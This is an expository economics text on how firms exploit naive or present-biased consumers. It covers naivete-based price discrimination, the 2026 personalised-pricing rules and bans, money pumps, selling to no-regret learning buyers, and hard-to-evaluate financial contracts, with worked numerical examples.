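People who repeatedly pay a charge they did not expect may revise their forecasts. American payday borrowers, who take small, expensive loans until their next payday, have many chances to learn this way. They borrowed $35 billion in 2016 and paid $6 billion in interest and fees, according to figures quoted in *Are High Interest Loans Predatory* (2020), the working-paper version of an article by Allcott and co-authors (2022).

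Allcott and co-authors found that only the least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated how much they would borrow in the future. The rest were right on average, so experience seems to correct the misprediction. Experience may not remove present bias, though. Borrowers were willing to pay for an incentive to stay out of debt, which makes sense only if they expected to borrow more than they wanted to.

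In the loan example, if the lender knows that β is 0.7, learning helps the borrower only when it is complete. If the borrower's β̂ falls from 0.8 to 0.71, the lender can cut the payment due from 75 to 70.5, and the borrower loses 29.5 instead of 25. A lender that doesn't know β may have to leave the payment at 75 because some of its customers have a higher β, and then a borrower whose β̂ falls below 0.75 is safe. Partial learning therefore helps more when the lender knows its customers only roughly.

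*Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Gottlieb and Zhang, 2021) shows that long contracts can also limit the harm. Suppose a customer values any future payment at 70% of an immediate one (β = 0.7). In January they sign a contract that promises 100 in March if they wait, or 70 in February if they don't. In February they take the 70, because the 100 in March is also worth only 70 to them at that point. But when they signed, they expected to wait for the 100, so they valued the contract at 70. If they had predicted that they would take the 70 in February, they would have valued it at only 49.

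Sellers who compete for this customer have no reason to offer too much in January and too little in February, because the two discounts cancel out. Present bias causes a loss only in the last month of the contract, when there is no later month in which to promise a reward. This loss shrinks towards zero as the contract gets longer. But the result fails if sellers do not know the customer's β or if the customer can also sign with other sellers, as is the case with most credit cards.

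### When deeper exploitation makes people think harder

Most of these models take the share of naive customers as given. Balzer and Young instead let each customer decide whether to think a contract through, which takes more effort for some than for others. They define the *depth* of exploitation as how much more a naive customer loses than a sophisticated one, and its *reach* as the share of customers who are naive. Customers have more reason to think when they stand to lose more, so deeper exploitation reaches fewer people.

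Suppose a game costs nothing to provide. In customers' long-run judgement, a full month of play does them 100 of harm, but when tempted they would pay 100 for it. Half a month halves both figures. The effort of thinking the contract through is spread evenly between 0 and 90 for nine in ten customers, and between 90 and 200 for the rest. Sophisticated customers don't play, so they bring in no profit.

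| Depth: loss to a naive customer | Reach: naive share | Monopolist's profit per 100 customers | Average loss per customer, including the effort of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75% | 938 | 21.9 |
| 50 | 50% | 1,250 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 9% | 455 | 50.5 |
| 200 | 0% | 0 | 55.0 |

If customers could not learn, a monopolist would sell naive customers a full month of play for 100, and they would lose 200 each. When customers can learn, that offer would make all of them think the contract through. The monopolist does best at a depth of 50, selling a quarter of a month for 25. Even customers who never think the contract through benefit, because the seller exploits them less to avoid alerting the others. Balzer and Young prove that this restraint never eliminates exploitation, since a naive customer is always worth more to the seller than a sophisticated one.

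Competition does not stop sellers from exploiting naive customers, because each seller must offer whatever looks best to those customers while still breaking even. In this example, that offer is free play plus a reward of 100 for a month without playing. Customers sign up for the reward but then play all month, so they lose 100. A seller who allowed only half a month of play could offer a reward of at most 50, because customers would actually collect a larger one. Its offer would look less generous than its rivals' offers, and it would lose its customers.

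Competition thus doubles the depth of exploitation from 50 to 100 and cuts the naive share from 50% to 9%. The average customer loses 50.5 instead of 37.5, mostly through the effort of self-defence. Looking only at the naive share would therefore give the misleading impression that competition had educated the public to its benefit.

This reversal depends on the product. If a gym membership costs 50 to supply and is worth 100 to someone who goes regularly, competition gives sophisticated members a gain of 50. Under Balzer and Young's formula, the extra effort of thinking amounts to at most about 18 per customer, so competition helps no matter how hard people find it to think. Balzer and Young expect competition to do harm mainly in markets for temptations such as gambling and smoking.

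Johnen (2017), discussed by Heidhues and Kőszegi, finds a similar contrast without any learning. If a monopolist offers a low introductory price followed by an expensive automatic renewal, sophisticated customers take the low price and cancel, which makes the monopolist more cautious. Under competition, naive customers can face a harsher contract.

The main weakness of Balzer and Young's model is its assumption that customers know how much they would gain by thinking, even though they cannot foresee the mistake that thinking would prevent. Balzer and Young reply that people may know they are prone to such mistakes in general, or may learn from experience and advice. Payday borrowers, who face large and repeated charges, mostly forecast well, while subscribers keep paying small charges for services they no longer value. That fits the model, in which higher stakes prompt more thinking, but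 payday borrowers also get more practice. Enke and co-authors (2023), whom Balzer and Young cite, found that very high stakes made people think harder but improved their decisions only slightly. If that is typical, exploiting customers more heavily is less risky for sellers than the model assumes.

The model implies that educating some customers can hurt others. Suppose a course makes thinking effortless for the 70% of customers who already found it easiest. The monopolist no longer gains from limiting the depth for these customers, so it raises the depth from 50 to 70. The average loss falls from 37.5 to 21, but the remaining 30% are worse off. Balzer and Young show that the average customer can also lose if the effort of thinking is distributed differently across customers. Education works more reliably when it reaches the people who find contracts hardest, because the seller then has to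 be more careful with everyone who is still naive.

A cooling-off period can fail for a different reason. Suppose it rescues half of the customers who did not think before signing. Thinking beforehand then becomes half as valuable, so the monopolist can double the depth from 50 to 100 without making anybody think harder. A quarter of customers now lose 100, instead of half losing 50, and the average loss including effort is still 37.5.

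## What changes when sellers can tell who is naive

Sellers in the models so far know roughly how many of their customers are naive, but not which ones. They can't find out by offering a menu of contracts when the fee is avoidable, because naive and sophisticated customers both expect to pay no fee and choose the same contract. A bank that wants to tell them apart needs outside information, such as how each customer managed their last account.

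Menus separate naive buyers from sophisticated ones better when sophisticated buyers can't avoid the charge. Suppose one investment fund costs 100 upfront with no other fees, and another costs 95 upfront plus an annual fee of 40 that every investor pays. A sophisticated investor sees that the second fund costs 135 over one year and takes the first. A naive investor overlooks the annual fee and takes the second because its upfront price is lower.

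In *naivete-based discrimination*, sellers offer buyers different terms according to how naive they are. Competing sellers have a stronger motive to learn how naive buyers are than to learn their tastes. If every product sells at cost, rational buyers pick whatever suits them, and a seller that knew their tastes in advance would earn nothing extra. Naive buyers are more profitable than sophisticated ones, so a seller can earn more by identifying them. Heidhues and Kőszegi base this argument loosely on work by Johnen, whose model of automatic renewals came up earlier.

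### Who knows, and who pays

In the running example with t at zero and a quarter of buyers naive, no seller can recognise the naive ones. Sophisticated buyers pay a subsidised price of 90, and naive buyers pay 130.

Suppose every seller can recognise naive buyers and can keep sophisticated buyers from taking offers meant for naive ones. Each naive buyer brings in a fee of 40, so sellers compete for naive buyers until the headline price in those offers falls to 60. Sophisticated buyers bring in no fee, so they pay a headline price of 100. Both groups pay 100 in total, and naive buyers no longer subsidise sophisticated ones.

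The outcome is very different if only one seller can recognise naive buyers. Its rivals must quote everyone the same price, and below 90 they would lose money even if they won the whole market. The informed seller can therefore offer naive buyers a price just under 90, be sure of winning them, and earn 90 + 40 − 100 = 30 on each. In general, it earns

(1 − α)·a_max

on each naive buyer.

The rivals can't keep charging 90, because they would be left with sophisticated buyers and lose 10 on each. If they all charged 100, the informed seller could raise its price to naive buyers to almost 100 too. But then a rival could cut its price to 99, win every buyer and make a profit of 9 on each. No fixed set of prices is stable, so sellers vary their prices unpredictably between 90 and 100. The informed seller still earns an average of 30 for each naive buyer in the market, and its rivals break even.

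| Who can recognise naive buyers | Naive buyers pay | Sophisticated buyers pay | Sellers' profit per 100 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No seller | 130 | 90 | 0 |
| One seller | about 134 on average | about 99 on average | 750 |
| All sellers | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The informed seller gets the 750 that sophisticated buyers used to receive. It loses that profit once its rivals have equally good information, so it has a strong incentive to keep its data private. The same applies to an AI seller that is better than its rivals at judging which customers are naive, for instance from how they talk to it.

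A price floor reduces what naive buyers gain when all sellers are informed. With a floor of 80, sellers can't lower the headline price for naive buyers to 60, so these buyers pay 120 in total and sellers keep 20 on each. The same floor had no effect when nobody could recognise naive buyers, because the headline price was already above it, at 90.

Real data would identify naive buyers imperfectly. Suppose every seller has a score that divides 100 buyers into two groups of 50. In the high-scoring group, 40% of buyers are naive, compared with 10% in the low-scoring group. Competition sets the headline price at 84 for the high-scoring group and 96 for the low-scoring group. The 20 naive buyers in the high-scoring group now pay 124 instead of 130, but the 5 naive buyers misclassified as sophisticated pay 136. The 30 sophisticated buyers in the high-scoring group get a larger subsidy than before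 because they look naive.

### When information makes the fee larger

In these examples, sellers charge naive buyers a fee of 40 whether or not they can tell who is naive. The information affects only the headline price. Often, though, a seller keeps a fee low because raising it would put off other customers or make the product worse for everyone. If the seller knows who is naive, it can raise the fee for those buyers alone.

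Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017), in *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, illustrate this with a bank that has no competitors. An account costs nothing to run, and customers value it at $3 without overdrafts. The bank charges a maintenance fee and an overdraft fee of at most $2 for each dollar overdrawn. If the overdraft fee is *a* dollars, light users overdraw by 2 − *a* dollars and heavy users by $2 more.

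Suppose a quarter of customers are heavy users and the bank can't tell who they are. It charges everyone $0.50 per dollar overdrawn. A higher fee would collect more from heavy users, but it would also discourage overdrafts that customers find useful. The bank would then have to lower the maintenance fee to keep those customers.

If the bank learns who the heavy users are, its response depends on why they overdraw:

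| Customer | Overdraft fee per dollar | Maintenance fee |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, if the bank can't tell them apart | $0.50 | $4.13 |
| Identified light user | $0 | $5 |
| Identified heavy user who plans to overdraw | $0 | $11 |
| Identified heavy user who overdraws by mistake | $2 | $3 |

Heavy users who plan to overdraw will pay a lot for an account with free overdrafts. The bank therefore removes their overdraft fee and charges them $11 for the account, which takes all the benefit they used to get. They are worse off, but the total gain to the bank and its customers rises because nobody gives up a useful overdraft any more.

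Heavy users who overdraw by mistake, perhaps by mistiming their bills, don't expect to overdraw, so they won't pay $11 for free overdrafts. The bank can profit from their mistakes only through the overdraft fee, so it raises the fee to $2. A naive customer, who was already $1 worse off than with no account, is now $4 worse off. Of the extra $3 they lose, the bank gains about $1.13. The remaining $1.87 is waste, because at $2 the customer gives up every overdraft that would have been worth having.

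Competition doesn't prevent this. Heidhues and Kőszegi show that it changes only the maintenance fee, not the overdraft fees. With perfect competition, when banks can't tell customers apart, sophisticated customers get a benefit of $5.13 and naive customers get $4.13. When banks can tell them apart, those benefits fall to $5 and $3. Banks make no profit in either case.

In the running example, naive buyers gained 30 when every seller could recognise them. They were already paying the highest possible fee, so being recognised only ended their subsidy to other buyers. Being recognised can hurt naive buyers if it also gives sellers a reason to charge them a larger fee.

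### Where the waste falls

Heidhues and Kőszegi show that naivete-based discrimination never makes everybody better off. Its effect on total welfare depends on which customers' trades the fee distorts.

In credit markets, lenders lend too much to everyone to collect unexpected interest from naive borrowers. A lender that knows more about its borrowers lends even more to those who are probably naive and less to the rest. The waste usually grows faster than the excess lending, so the extra harm to the first group outweighs the benefit to the second. In the bank example, raising the fee from $0.50 to $2 wastes another $1.87 per naive customer, while cutting it from $0.50 to zero saves only about $0.13 per sophisticated customer.

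*Using Information about Naivete to Price Discriminate* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2014) shows that information about who is naive lowers welfare when k′(a)/k″(a) rises with a, where k(a) is the waste caused by an additional price a. Waste that grows with the square of a meets this condition, and exponential growth is the borderline case. For credit, it is enough that borrowers are "prudent", as most people seem to be, which roughly means that they save more when their future income is less certain.

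Information can instead reduce waste when the waste comes from sophisticated buyers' efforts to avoid the fee. In the earlier example where avoiding the fee takes effort worth 6, sophisticated buyers waste 450 for every 100 buyers in the market. Sellers who recognise these buyers have no reason to charge them a hidden fee, so the effort stops and the 450 is saved. But sophisticated buyers still lose, because they now pay 100, whereas before they paid 90 and spent effort worth 6. Heidhues and Kőszegi give the example of mobile phone plans, where sophisticated buyers give up useful calls to avoid penalties. Perfect information gives the best possible result in such a market, but imperfect information often makes things worse, because sophisticated buyers who end up in a mostly naive group face a larger fee and do more to avoid it.

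A seller's knowledge of which customers are naive makes no difference to total welfare if the waste comes only from those customers. Suppose a car dealer sells rust-proofing that costs money to apply and does nothing. Naive customers buy it and sophisticated ones refuse. Offering it to everybody costs the dealer nothing, so the dealer sells the same amount whether or not it knows who is naive.

These cases leave out people who shouldn't buy the product at all, which the 2014 paper also covers. Suppose the value people place on the product in the running example is spread evenly between 0 and 200. With a headline price of 90 for everyone, people who value the product at between 90 and 100 buy it, although it costs more to supply than it is worth to them. The waste is 25 per 100 people. If all sellers can recognise naive buyers, the headline price for those buyers falls to 60, and many more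 of them buy the product despite valuing it at less than its cost. Sophisticated buyers no longer add to the waste, but the total rises to 100 per 100 people.

A single market can have several of these distortions at once. Heidhues and Kőszegi say that nobody knows how the distortions interact with each other or with ordinary price discrimination.

### Personalised prices without naivete

Ordinary personalised pricing uses data to estimate what a buyer is willing to pay, and it can strengthen competition. Suppose all buyers are rational, there is no hidden fee, and market power t is 20. With one price for everyone, both sellers charge 120.

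Now suppose both sellers know where each buyer is on the line between them. To win over a buyer who prefers its rival, a seller will cut its price to that buyer as far as 100. The nearer seller can therefore charge only 100 plus the extra inconvenience of going to the rival. A buyer at distance y from the nearer seller pays

100 + 20(1 − 2y)

which is 120 for buyers right next to a seller and 100 for those in the middle. The average falls from 120 to 110, and nobody pays more than before. A seller with one price has to weigh a price cut against the money it loses on loyal customers, but a seller with personalised prices can compete for each buyer separately.

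This result depends on both sellers having the data. Rhodes and Zhou (2024) found that buyers can be worse off when only some firms can personalise prices than when all or none can. The FTC cites this work in its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) and also notes that a monopolist with perfect information could charge every buyer the most they would pay. In the running example, naive buyers likewise pay the most when only one seller has the data.

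### Evidence that sellers target naive buyers

The most direct evidence comes from two studies, cited by Heidhues and Kőszegi, of mortgage advertising and credit-card offers. Gurun and co-authors (2016) found that lenders aimed advertisements for expensive mortgages at less sophisticated populations. Ru and Schoar (2016) found that card companies sent less educated people offers with low introductory interest rates but high late fees, over-limit fees and penalty rates.

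Less educated borrowers may be more likely to default, so higher prices alone would not be good evidence that lenders were targeting naivete. The low introductory rates are harder to explain by default risk alone, which gives lenders little reason to make the beginning of the loan cheap and the penalties expensive. Lenders would have a reason to do this if they expected borrowers to overlook the penalties. Heidhues and Kőszegi still call the evidence inconclusive.

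Ru and Schoar also found that card companies used menus of different cards. Cards with rewards that attract less sophisticated customers had more of their cost in later fees, while cards offering air miles, which mainly attract sophisticated customers, charged more upfront. Sellers can evidently sort some customers without outside data, then use data to choose who sees which offer.

Heidhues and Kőszegi point out that the market outcome would be the same if different firms offered the two sets of terms. Some mortgage lenders could specialise in deceptive loans and advertise to people likely to misread them, while others sell ordinary loans to everyone else. A regulator checking whether any one lender charged its customers different prices would not detect this.

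### Evidence of personalised prices

It is less clear how often sellers personalise the price itself. In January 2025, the FTC published a study, begun in 2024, of firms that help retailers set prices using personal data. Genn, DiResta and Williford write in *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) that the study confirmed the practice was widespread. But the FTC wrote in August 2026 that the extent of personalised pricing was not well understood. The retail analyst Neil Saunders said in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026) that personalised pricing was not yet common among mainstream retailers, though AI was making it easier.

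Target's app listed a television at $499 or $599 depending on where the shopper was standing, according to an investigation described by Kim (2026) in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*. Kim also lists Uber, Lyft, Instacart and airlines among the companies that have faced scrutiny, many of which deny personalising prices. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports that Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a Californian lawsuit over location-based prices. Hotel websites quoted a reporter higher prices for the same New York rooms when the browser appeared to be in San Francisco rather than Phoenix. A whistleblower alleged that a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low.

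Most of these sellers were apparently estimating how much a buyer would pay or how easily the buyer could go elsewhere. Someone with a dying phone would pay more out of desperation rather than naivety. None of the cases shows a seller predicting who would overlook a fee and setting that person's fee accordingly. The FTC's hypothetical of a ride-hailing company that charges more to people without a competitor's app comes closer, because such people may be less likely to compare prices. But people who don't compare prices may still understand the price they pay.

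The FTC may soon have better evidence, because in October 2026 it ordered nine companies to explain how they personalise prices and pay (FTC, 2026). According to Smalley, the companies include major airlines, Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target.

### Disclosure rules

The FTC's proposed policy on personalised pricing, dated 19 August 2026, relies on its existing powers against unfair and deceptive practices. The FTC says Congress has not given it the power to ban personalised pricing outright. Under the proposal, where people reasonably expect everyone to see the same price, a seller should clearly disclose that the price is personalised, what the personalisation is based on, and what types of data the seller used. A label such as "specially selected" would not be enough. The FTC has left open whether some personalised prices might be unfair even when the seller discloses everything.

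The public had 30 days to comment, and the policy still appeared to be a proposal in early December. Even a final version would not be binding, and the FTC would have to prove in each case that a seller had broken an existing law.

*Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy* (Bó, Chen and Hakimov, 2024) suggests that disclosure helps only when people can see how the data relate to the product. In an experiment, the researchers offered Americans a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning £5. They first trained a pricing model on the answers of people who had no reason to lie. Later participants knew that a model would use their answers to set their price. Some answered questions about financial risk, and others rated types of film, which can also predict a taste for gambling. Participants could then pay to hide their answers and get a standard price.

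| | Questions about risk | Film ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which answers differed significantly from the training group | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Predicted willingness to pay | significantly lower than in the training group | no significant difference |

People who answered the risk questions were therefore able to lower their price, but those who rated films were not. The film group also paid to hide their answers less often, and more of them failed to do so when it would have saved money. Bó and colleagues think these participants didn't realise that film ratings could reveal much about what they would pay for a lottery ticket.

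Participants in both groups knew that the price was personalised and which answers it was based on, which is most of what the FTC wants sellers to disclose. Customers of an AI seller that draws on many weakly related pieces of data would be in the same position as the film group. However, participants could not respond to the disclosure by buying from another shop, which the FTC mentions as one way to avoid a personalised price.

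Disclosure has a further problem when sellers personalise prices by naivete. In the running example, informed sellers offer naive buyers a headline price of 60 and everyone else 100. Naive buyers would see a notice that the seller had used personal data to set the price next to what looks like an unusually good deal. To be useful, the notice would have to include the further 40 that the seller expects them to pay later.

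### Bans

States and cities have gone further than the FTC. Genn and colleagues list the following state laws:

| State | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Bans surveillance pricing by food retailers | In effect since 1 October 2026 |
| New Jersey | Bans personalised algorithmic pricing by grocery retailers and delivery platforms | Signed 23 July 2026 |
| Connecticut | Requires disclosure of some personalised prices | In effect since 1 October 2026 |
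| New York | One Fair Price Act | Passed by the legislature in June 2026 |

The New York act would ban personalised prices online and in shops, with some exceptions. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by mid-November, and supporters feared she would negotiate amendments that would weaken it. Seattle adopted its own ban in October.

New York City's council passed a ban on surveillance pricing on 12 November by 44 votes to 5. The bill would allow fines of up to $1,000 per violation, but exempts genuine discounts and loyalty schemes. On 17 November it was awaiting the mayor's signature. Uber was among the companies that had argued against it, according to *Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council* (Tissera, 2026).

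Supporters of bans object to the data collection as well as the prices. *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (Schwartz, 2026) describes personalised prices as one result of companies harvesting people's browsing history and location. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that buyers lose the advantage of anonymity when a seller sets its price. Buyers also can't easily tell whether a price is personalised, because each sees only their own screen.

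The main economic argument against a ban is that some buyers pay less under personalised pricing. New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said of companies using personal data to set prices that "you only stand to lose", but this is not true in every market. In the example without naive buyers, a ban would raise the average price from 110 to 120. With naive buyers, its effect depends on who has the data:

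| Before the ban | Effect on naive buyers | Effect on sophisticated buyers |
|---|---|---|
| One informed seller | Save about 4 | Save about 9 |
| All sellers informed | Lose 30 | Save 10 |
| All banks informed, in the competitive bank example | Gain $1.13 | Gain $0.13 |

The case for a ban is therefore strongest where one seller knows much more than its rivals, or where information leads sellers to charge larger fees. It is weaker where well-informed sellers compete hard and the fee is already at its maximum.

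The new laws also cover few of the markets where economists have found the most naivete. Maryland and New Jersey regulate groceries, which have few hidden fees compared with credit cards, bank accounts and mortgages. The FTC's policy applies where buyers expect a uniform price, and it lists credit and insurance as products whose prices necessarily vary from person to person. A ban on personalised prices would not cover a specialist lender that charges every customer the same price but advertises only to people likely to misunderstand the loan.

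Limiting the fee itself would affect those lenders too. An informed seller in the running example earns (1 − α)·a_max on each naive buyer, so lowering the maximum fee from 40 to 20 would reduce that profit from 30 to 15. Sellers would then have less reason to collect the data. A regulator can also check a list of fees more easily than a pricing algorithm.

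## How much a stronger reasoner can take from a weaker one

A seller who can recognise naive buyers has an information advantage over its rivals until they get the same data. A seller may also profit by reasoning further than its customers about facts that both sides can see. To measure this second advantage, economists and computer scientists assume that the weaker side follows a particular rule and work out how much someone who knows the rule could take.

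### Money pumps

A money pump, or Dutch book, is a series of trades that a person accepts one at a time but that together leave them poorer. Economists have used the idea to argue that people with inconsistent preferences cannot matter much in an economy, because traders would soon bankrupt them.

Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives an example based on present bias. Someone has 3 units of food for Monday, 2 for Tuesday and 1 for Wednesday. They give everything later than today half weight (β = 0.5), but wrongly expect to treat Tuesday and Wednesday equally once Tuesday comes (β̂ = 1). On Monday, they value their food at

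ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃)

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts for the three days. They would like equal amounts on Tuesday and Wednesday, so a trader offers to even these out and keeps a little food as payment. On Tuesday, the person gives Wednesday half weight and wants twice as much food today as tomorrow. The trader offers to move food back to Tuesday, and again keeps a little.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Total |
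|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| One trader, after Monday's trade | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 5.83 |
| One trader, after Tuesday's trade | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 5.67 |
| Competing traders, after Monday's trade | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Competing traders, after Tuesday's trade | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

With only one trader, the person ends up with less food on every day. Competition among several traders pushes the price to one unit for one unit. The person still changes their mind on Tuesday but always holds 6 units in total, so at least one of the three days must end up with at least as much food as it had at the start.

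Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove in *Safety in Markets* that no consumer in a competitive economy falls for a money pump, a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with, whatever they believe about their own future behaviour. The theorem requires time-separable preferences, meaning, for example, that the value of Tuesday's food does not depend on how much the person ate on Monday. This excludes habits and addictions. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives an alternative condition that also rules out money pumps in a market.

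The theorem also assumes that trading is free. Suppose each trade in the competitive example costs 0.1 units of food. The person would still make both trades, losing 0.2 units to return to their original position and ending up with 5.8. Yariv and Laibson (2004), in an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, find that when trading is costly, Dutch books are plausible only if people misjudge their own future behaviour. Someone with the same present bias who foresaw Tuesday's change of mind would refuse Monday's trade, and even a monopolist could take nothing from them.

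Some people have cyclic preferences, meaning they would pay to swap A for B, B for C, and C for A. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a way to take money from such a person even if they look ahead to later trades.

Trading can still leave a person worse off when they escape the money pump and competition between traders keeps prices fair. Suppose they start with 2.5 units for Monday, 2 for Tuesday and 1.5 for Wednesday. On Monday they move half a unit from the later days to Monday, and on Tuesday they move another half unit from Wednesday to Tuesday. They finish with 3, 2 and 1. They still have 6 units in total, but the result is worse than not trading, whether judged by their preferences on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday.

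Another kind of mistake can persist in a market. In *Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008), people look at one owner of a lottery and buy it if that owner did well. Suppose half of the owners gain 10 and half lose 20. Half of potential buyers will look at a winner and buy, although the average owner loses 5.

Rubinstein and Spiegler show that such buyers can be exploited through speculative trade in a worthless asset. An owner can profit only by selling the asset for more than they paid, so every happy owner whom buyers meet has made money from another buyer. These buyers misjudge the asset and not just themselves, a mistake that Laibson and Yariv's theorem does not cover. The remedy is to gather more evidence. In the lottery example, a buyer who averaged three owners' results would buy only one time in eight.

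### Buyers who learn by trial and error

A buyer who does not know what a seller will charge can try different options and repeat what works. With a *no-regret* learning rule, the buyer does about as well in the long run as if they had always chosen the best single option. Some bidders in online advertising auctions leave the learning to commercial software. Nekipelov and co-authors (2015) found that the behaviour of most bidders on Bing was consistent with no-regret learning.

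Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, study how much a seller who plans ahead could earn from such a buyer. They focus on *mean-based* learning rules, which almost always choose the option with the best total result so far. Many standard learning rules are mean-based.

This example rescales one of theirs. A daily service costs nothing to provide and has four customers, who value it at 100, 50, 25 and 25 a day. A seller who charges a fixed price of 25, 50 or 100 earns 100 a day, or 12,000 over 120 days, and no other fixed price earns more.

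Now suppose the seller gives the service away for 60 days and then charges 100 a day. Each customer keeps buying until their total gain falls to zero:

| Value per day | Days of use | Total value received | Total paid | Customer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 12,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 50 | 120 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| 25 | 80 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 25 | 80 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

The seller earns 16,000 instead of 12,000. The customer who values the service at 50 gains 3,000 in the free period and then loses it all at 50 a day. They still meet the no-regret standard, because buying every day and never buying would both have left them with zero. They would have been 3,000 better off if they had stopped on day 60, but the standard only compares their result with making the same choice every day.

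A seller can earn even more by offering several options. Each is a bargain at first and overpriced later, and the seller times the changes so that every customer always buys something but ends up with almost no gain. Braverman and colleagues prove that this lets the seller take nearly all of the value the service creates, which is 24,000 in this example. The seller can set the schedule in advance and doesn't need to know how much any customer values the service. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to auctions with several bidders.

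Most people would cancel soon after a free service started to cost twice what it was worth to them. Braverman and colleagues accept that continuing to pay looks irrational, but point out that a buyer who doesn't know the seller's plan can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or temporary. Their result fits bidding software better than it fits people. The evidence from Bing is also weaker than it may seem, because it suggests that bidders had little regret but not that they used a mean-based rule.

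### What protects a learning buyer

The customers in this example can stop buying at any time, but under the rule they follow, they stay. A competitor would help them more. Suppose a rival charges 25 every day and customers keep track of what each seller would have given them. By day 60, the planning seller has charged nothing and saved each customer 1,500 compared with the rival. It then costs them 75 a day more than the rival, so all four customers leave after another 20 days. Over the 80 days, they have paid an average of 25 a day, the same as the rival's price. If the rival sold at cost, the planning seller would make no profit, as in the competitive benchmark.

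Customers who refuse to pay more than the service is worth to them are only partly protected. Suppose the seller offers one plan at 50 a day from the start and another at 25 a day from day 41. The customers who value the service at 25 wait for the cheaper plan, and the customer who values it at 50 switches to that plan as soon as it begins. The customer who values it at 100 has gained 2,000 from the expensive plan by day 40. The total gain from the cheaper plan would not match the total from the expensive one until day 120, so this customer keeps paying 50. The seller earns 14,000, which is less than from overcharging but more than from any fixed price.

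The protection buyers get from refusing to overpay depends on how much their values differ. Braverman and colleagues describe a market with values between 1 and H in which the best fixed price earns 1, total value is about ln H, and a seller facing buyers who never overpay can earn an amount that grows like ln(ln H). As H increases, the seller's advantage over a fixed price grows without limit, but the seller's share of the total value shrinks.

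A better learning rule, proposed by Braverman and colleagues, removes the seller's advantage. A buyer who follows it also compares their results with what they would have got by acting as if the product were worth less to them. In the original example, the customer who values the service at 50 would copy those who value it at 25 and leave on day 80. That customer would keep a gain of 2,000, and the seller's revenue would fall from 16,000 to 12,000.

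The proof starts from the fact that, in the long run, no buyer using this rule would have preferred what a buyer with a lower value received. The average amounts that buyers get and pay are therefore like a menu from which each buyer would choose their own item. Myerson showed in 1981 that no such menu earns more from a single buyer than the best fixed price. The rule therefore protects the buyer from manipulation, but the seller can still charge the monopoly price.

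In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) explains a related protection for simple repeated games with known payoffs, called a *no-swap-regret* rule. The rule keeps a separate record of what happened while the learner was taking each action. When the learner switches to a new action, it starts collecting fresh evidence, so a long run of good past results can't mask a change in conditions. Against such a learner, an opponent gains nothing in the long run by planning a sequence of moves instead of choosing one fixed strategy. However, the learner may take a very long time to reach this level of protection.

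*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) proves that if a learning rule can build up large swap regret, there is some opponent against whom the learner would do better with any no-swap-regret rule.

Protection for one learner does not always extend to a group. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, give the example of sellers whose pricing software faces the owner of an online marketplace. Even if every seller uses a no-swap-regret rule, the owner may be able to manipulate them as a group. They can prevent this by adopting a set of rules designed to work together, but in general the calculations are as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, which computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can always do. (In auctions of a single item, Braverman and colleagues' own rule does protect several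 bidders at once.)

The manipulator's calculations can be hard too. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) finds that working out the best strategy against a standard learner can be infeasible. This gives the buyer only limited protection, because a seller can gain without the best strategy. Giving the service away for 60 days and then charging 100 took almost no calculation.

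### Contracts that nobody can check

A buyer who learns can escape exploitation by reasoning better, but even the most capable buyer may be unable to work out what some contracts are worth.

Multiplying 7019 by 5683 is easy, but finding those two factors from their product, 39,888,977, takes much longer. If the product had 1,000 digits, no known method on an ordinary computer could find its factors in a reasonable time. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes a hypothetical contract that specifies such a number and pays out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded, is the last digit of one of the number's factors. The seller made the number by multiplying the factors, so it knows roughly what the contract is worth, while an investment bank would have no idea.

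Arora and colleagues argue that a seller could hide bad loans in ordinary-looking financial products. A bank has many groups of similar loans, such as mortgages from one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. The bank knows which groups are bad, while buyers know only how many bad groups there are likely to be. The bank combines loans from different groups into packages, and each package pays a fixed sum unless too many of its loans default.

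Suppose a package of 100 loans pays nothing if more than 60 of them default. Good loans default half the time, and bad loans always default. The package pays nothing 1.8% of the time if it has no bad loans and 46% of the time if it has 20. The seller needs to include only a modest number of bad loans because defaults in a package of D loans normally vary by only about √D/2 from the average.

If the seller has 1,000 packages and 2,000 bad loans to place, the arrangement matters a great deal:

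| Where the bad loans go | Expected number of failed packages |
|---|---|
| No bad loans | 18 |
| 2 in every package | 27 |
| 20 in each of 100 packages | 61 |

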